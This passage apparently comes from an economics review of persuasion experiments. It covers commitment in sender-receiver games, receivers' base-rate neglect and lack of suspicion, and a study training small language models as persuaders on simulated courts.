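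The method also relies on a judge who treats each case separately. A judge who knew what the prosecutor was doing could acquit whenever the evidence fell short of proof. The prosecutor would conclude that only proof would persuade her and bring it against every guilty defendant, so all her verdicts would be correct. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a related problem in which the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior. They construct learning methods that still work when the receiver deliberately misleads the sender.

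Persuaders without an algorithm have to rely on their own sense of how other people reason, which Agranov and Detkova (2025) tested in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*. Subjects thought that new evidence would not, on average, shift the belief of someone who shared their prior. That is false of someone who neglects base rates, so a persuader with this view would have no reason to try empty reports. When priors differed, subjects expected evidence to bring the other person closer to their own prior, but the quality of the evidence affected this expectation less than it should have. Detkova's thesis attributes this partly to subjects' own underreaction and partly to their recognition that others underreact. So people seem to have noticed underreaction, which calls for stronger evidence, but missed base-rate neglect, which would let a persuader succeed with weaker evidence.

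### How senders use commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego turned the prosecutor's problem into a laboratory game. An urn holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender wins $2 whenever she guesses red. The sender first chooses how often he will send each message ("red", "blue" or nothing) for each colour, and the receiver sees this plan. He may then learn the colour and get a chance to change the plan in secret. The chance that the original plan stands, which measures his commitment, was 20%, 80% or 100%. In half of the treatments he could send any message, and in the rest he could only tell the truth or stay silent.

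Preliminary figures come from an earlier presentation, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017). In the experiment, 384 subjects played 25 paid rounds in fixed roles with changing partners. The table gives the correlation between the ball and the receiver's guess over the last 15 rounds. A correlation of 0 means the receiver learned nothing, and 1 means she always guessed correctly.

| | 20% commitment | 80% | 100% |
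|---|---|---|---|
| **Any message allowed** | | | |
| Theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real senders, perfect guesser | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Real senders, real receivers | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **Truth or silence only** | | | |
| Theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real senders, perfect guesser | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Real senders, real receivers | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative. At 80% commitment, senders who could say anything publicly announced plans that gave some information, but sent messages that gave none when they could secretly change them, so they clearly understood the difference between the two situations.

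The senders were not good at exploiting it. With full commitment and free messages, a sender does best to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which makes a receiver just willing to guess red. On average, real senders said "red" for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones. If one sender had followed that average plan, the message "red" would have justified only a 46% belief that the ball was red, and a perfect guesser would have guessed blue.

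With verifiable messages and full commitment, the sender should stay silent about all the red balls and half the blue ones, so that silence becomes the persuasive message. About half of the observed plans resembled this. In another third, senders showed the red balls and hid the blue ones, as they would have had to do without commitment. A receiver who has read such a plan can infer that a hidden ball is blue. Fréchette and colleagues call this failure "commitment blindness".

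One treatment helps show whether underinference protects people. It changed the receivers' payoffs so that a perfect guesser would say red only when red was at least 75% likely, which gives senders the same problem as a stubborn receiver would. Senders should have responded with much better information, raising the correlation for a perfect guesser from 0.50 to 0.79. It actually rose from 0.34 to 0.45, and the correlation with real guesses stayed at about 0.20. The stubborn judge in the earlier calculations was right 87% of the time because the prosecutor adapted fully to her, whereas these senders adapted only a little.

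In every treatment, most receivers' guesses were consistent at least 90% of the time with guessing red when the correct probability of red was above a personal cutoff. But their guesses responded too weakly to the evidence and also depended on the wording of the message. When any message was allowed, the word "blue" made a guess of red 11 to 18 points less likely, even after allowing for what the sender's plan implied, and no distortion function can describe this effect.

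### Two errors in the same receiver

A receiver who guesses wrong may have weighed the evidence badly, or may not have considered why the sender chose it. In *Online Appendix for Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, Geng and Guan separate these two errors by asking for beliefs three times in each round.

In one version of their game, the persuader secretly picks one of two packs of boxes, one with 60% red boxes and the other with 20%, and a box is drawn from it. He also picks a test that shows the box's colour correctly either 75% or 100% of the time. The receiver states the chance that the box is red before learning which test he picked, after learning it, and again after seeing the result. Then she decides whether to trade. She gains 5 points from trading if the box is red and loses 4 if it is blue, so she should trade when the chance of red is at least 44%. The persuader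 gains 2 points from a trade if the box is red and 11 if it is blue.

The weaker test should make the receiver suspicious. In equilibrium, a persuader who chose it would also have chosen the poor pack, so a "red" result would justify a belief of only 43%, and she should refuse to trade. In a follow-up experiment that didn't ask for beliefs, receivers in this position traded 70% of the time. Receivers in the main experiment behaved similarly, so asking about beliefs didn't cause the mistake.

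The change between a receiver's second and third answers shows how she weighs evidence. Across four versions of the game, with 224 receivers in total, the estimated β lay between 0.60 and 0.88, and α between 0.17 and 0.47. Because α was well below β in every version, receivers neglected their priors more than they underweighted the evidence. By Kobayashi's formula, any of these combinations of α and β would give the prosecutor at least 66 convictions in 100, compared with 60 from a correct updater. However, careless reporting of the second belief would lower the estimate of α and so exaggerate how much receivers neglect their priors.

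The change between the receiver's first and second answers shows how suspicious she is. On a scale from 0, for someone who fully understands the persuader's motives, to 1, for someone who ignores them, the median receiver scored 0.87. Guan's *The Errors behind Being Persuaded* calls the two errors "comparable in magnitude", but its online appendix defines this loosely, as neither error having more than ten times the effect of the other. Across all the situations receivers could meet, the lack of suspicion had the larger effect for 64% to 86% of receivers, depending on the version.

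The two errors were also nearly unrelated, with correlations mostly between 0.06 and 0.19, and between 0.08 and 0.28 after correcting for measurement error. Someone who handles probabilities well may still take a persuader's choices at face value. Receivers who had taken a course in probability or statistics were somewhat closer to Bayes' rule but no more suspicious, and a course in game theory made no clear difference to either error. A persuader who measured how a customer responds to neutral evidence would therefore learn very little about how much she trusts him.

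Persuaders did take advantage of these errors. In the version described above, their most common choice was the poor pack with the weaker test, at 42%. At the acceptance rates from the follow-up, that combination earned them about 1.8 points more than no trade, compared with 1.2 for the equilibrium choice, the good pack with the exact test.

Receivers nonetheless did well. In a further 26% of cases persuaders paired the weaker test with the *good* pack, so given how persuaders actually behaved, a "red" result from the weaker test justified a belief of about 62%, and trading was the better choice. The persuaders' choices and the acceptance rates together imply that receivers in this version earned about one point a round more than if they had refused every trade. Receivers were too trusting by the standards of equilibrium, but on average persuaders did not manipulate them in the sense used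 here. In the versions where the persuader saw the colour of the box before choosing the test, trading after the same result was a losing choice, but receivers still did it more than half the time.

### Practising on simulated people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a persuader might prefer to rehearse on a simulation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the role of a court, with evidence from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one trial, George Gowens was accused of taking a one-pound note from Ann Griffiths, who said he tore it from her hand.

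Cheng and colleagues split each trial into separate pieces of evidence. A language model labelled how strongly each piece pointed to guilt and which pieces overlapped, and human raters largely agreed with the labels. The simulated court saw the evidence in three stages, either with the prosecution's best material first or in the reverse order. Some models received no instructions about how to update. Others received one of four rules: Bayes' rule, a pull towards a fixed belief (linear underreaction is one case), Grether's rule, or a version of linear underreaction in which the court chooses how far to resist the evidence, weighing accuracy against the comfort of keeping its old belief.

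Without instructions, the larger models followed Bayes' rule fairly closely, so they are poor stand-ins for people who don't follow it. When prompted, they could approximately follow the other rules, but small models could not. Training small models on the rules reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% at parameter values they had not seen before. Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as persuaders. Those that practised on a variety of simulated receivers shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian ones, even when the target was the language model GPT-5-mini.

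These figures measure how faithfully a model follows an equation and how well a persuader trained on such models does against another model. They don't measure how well any of the four rules fits people's choices. A persuader who practised on receivers with the wrong α and β would learn to do well against those receivers, and he would run the same risk as the prosecutor who misjudges a real judge. But the improvement from practising on varied receivers suggests that he might not need to know the exact rule, since he could prepare for many at once.

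### What experiments have and haven't caught

The best-documented form of exploitation relies on a lack of suspicion. Senders in Deversi and colleagues' game, and persuaders in Geng and Guan's, profited from vagueness when receivers didn't consider why they were being vague. They didn't measure anyone's bias, because vagueness works on any naive receiver and they could see from their earnings whether it worked.

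There is much less evidence that senders exploit how people *weigh* what they see. The conviction rates for judges with different values of α, β and χ, the dealer's unlimited profits, the drift from empty reports and the hundred correlated messages are all derived from formulas. Experiments do show that receivers misweigh evidence, as the formulas assume, and Geng and Guan found this in a persuasion game, with α below β, which favors the prosecutor. But none of these experiments tested whether senders earn more when told the receiver's measured weights. In Fréchette and colleagues' game, senders often failed to exploit receivers even in the standard way, which doesn't require knowing what mistakes receivers make.

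Those senders were amateurs who had 25 rounds to learn and a different partner each time. A company that sends several versions of a message to a million customers and keeps the one that sells best is in a stronger position, and it may end up exploiting base-rate neglect without knowing that the error exists. The experiments do little to rule this out, but they do suggest that a salesman relying on his own judgement will more often profit from a customer's trust than from her mistakes with probabilities.
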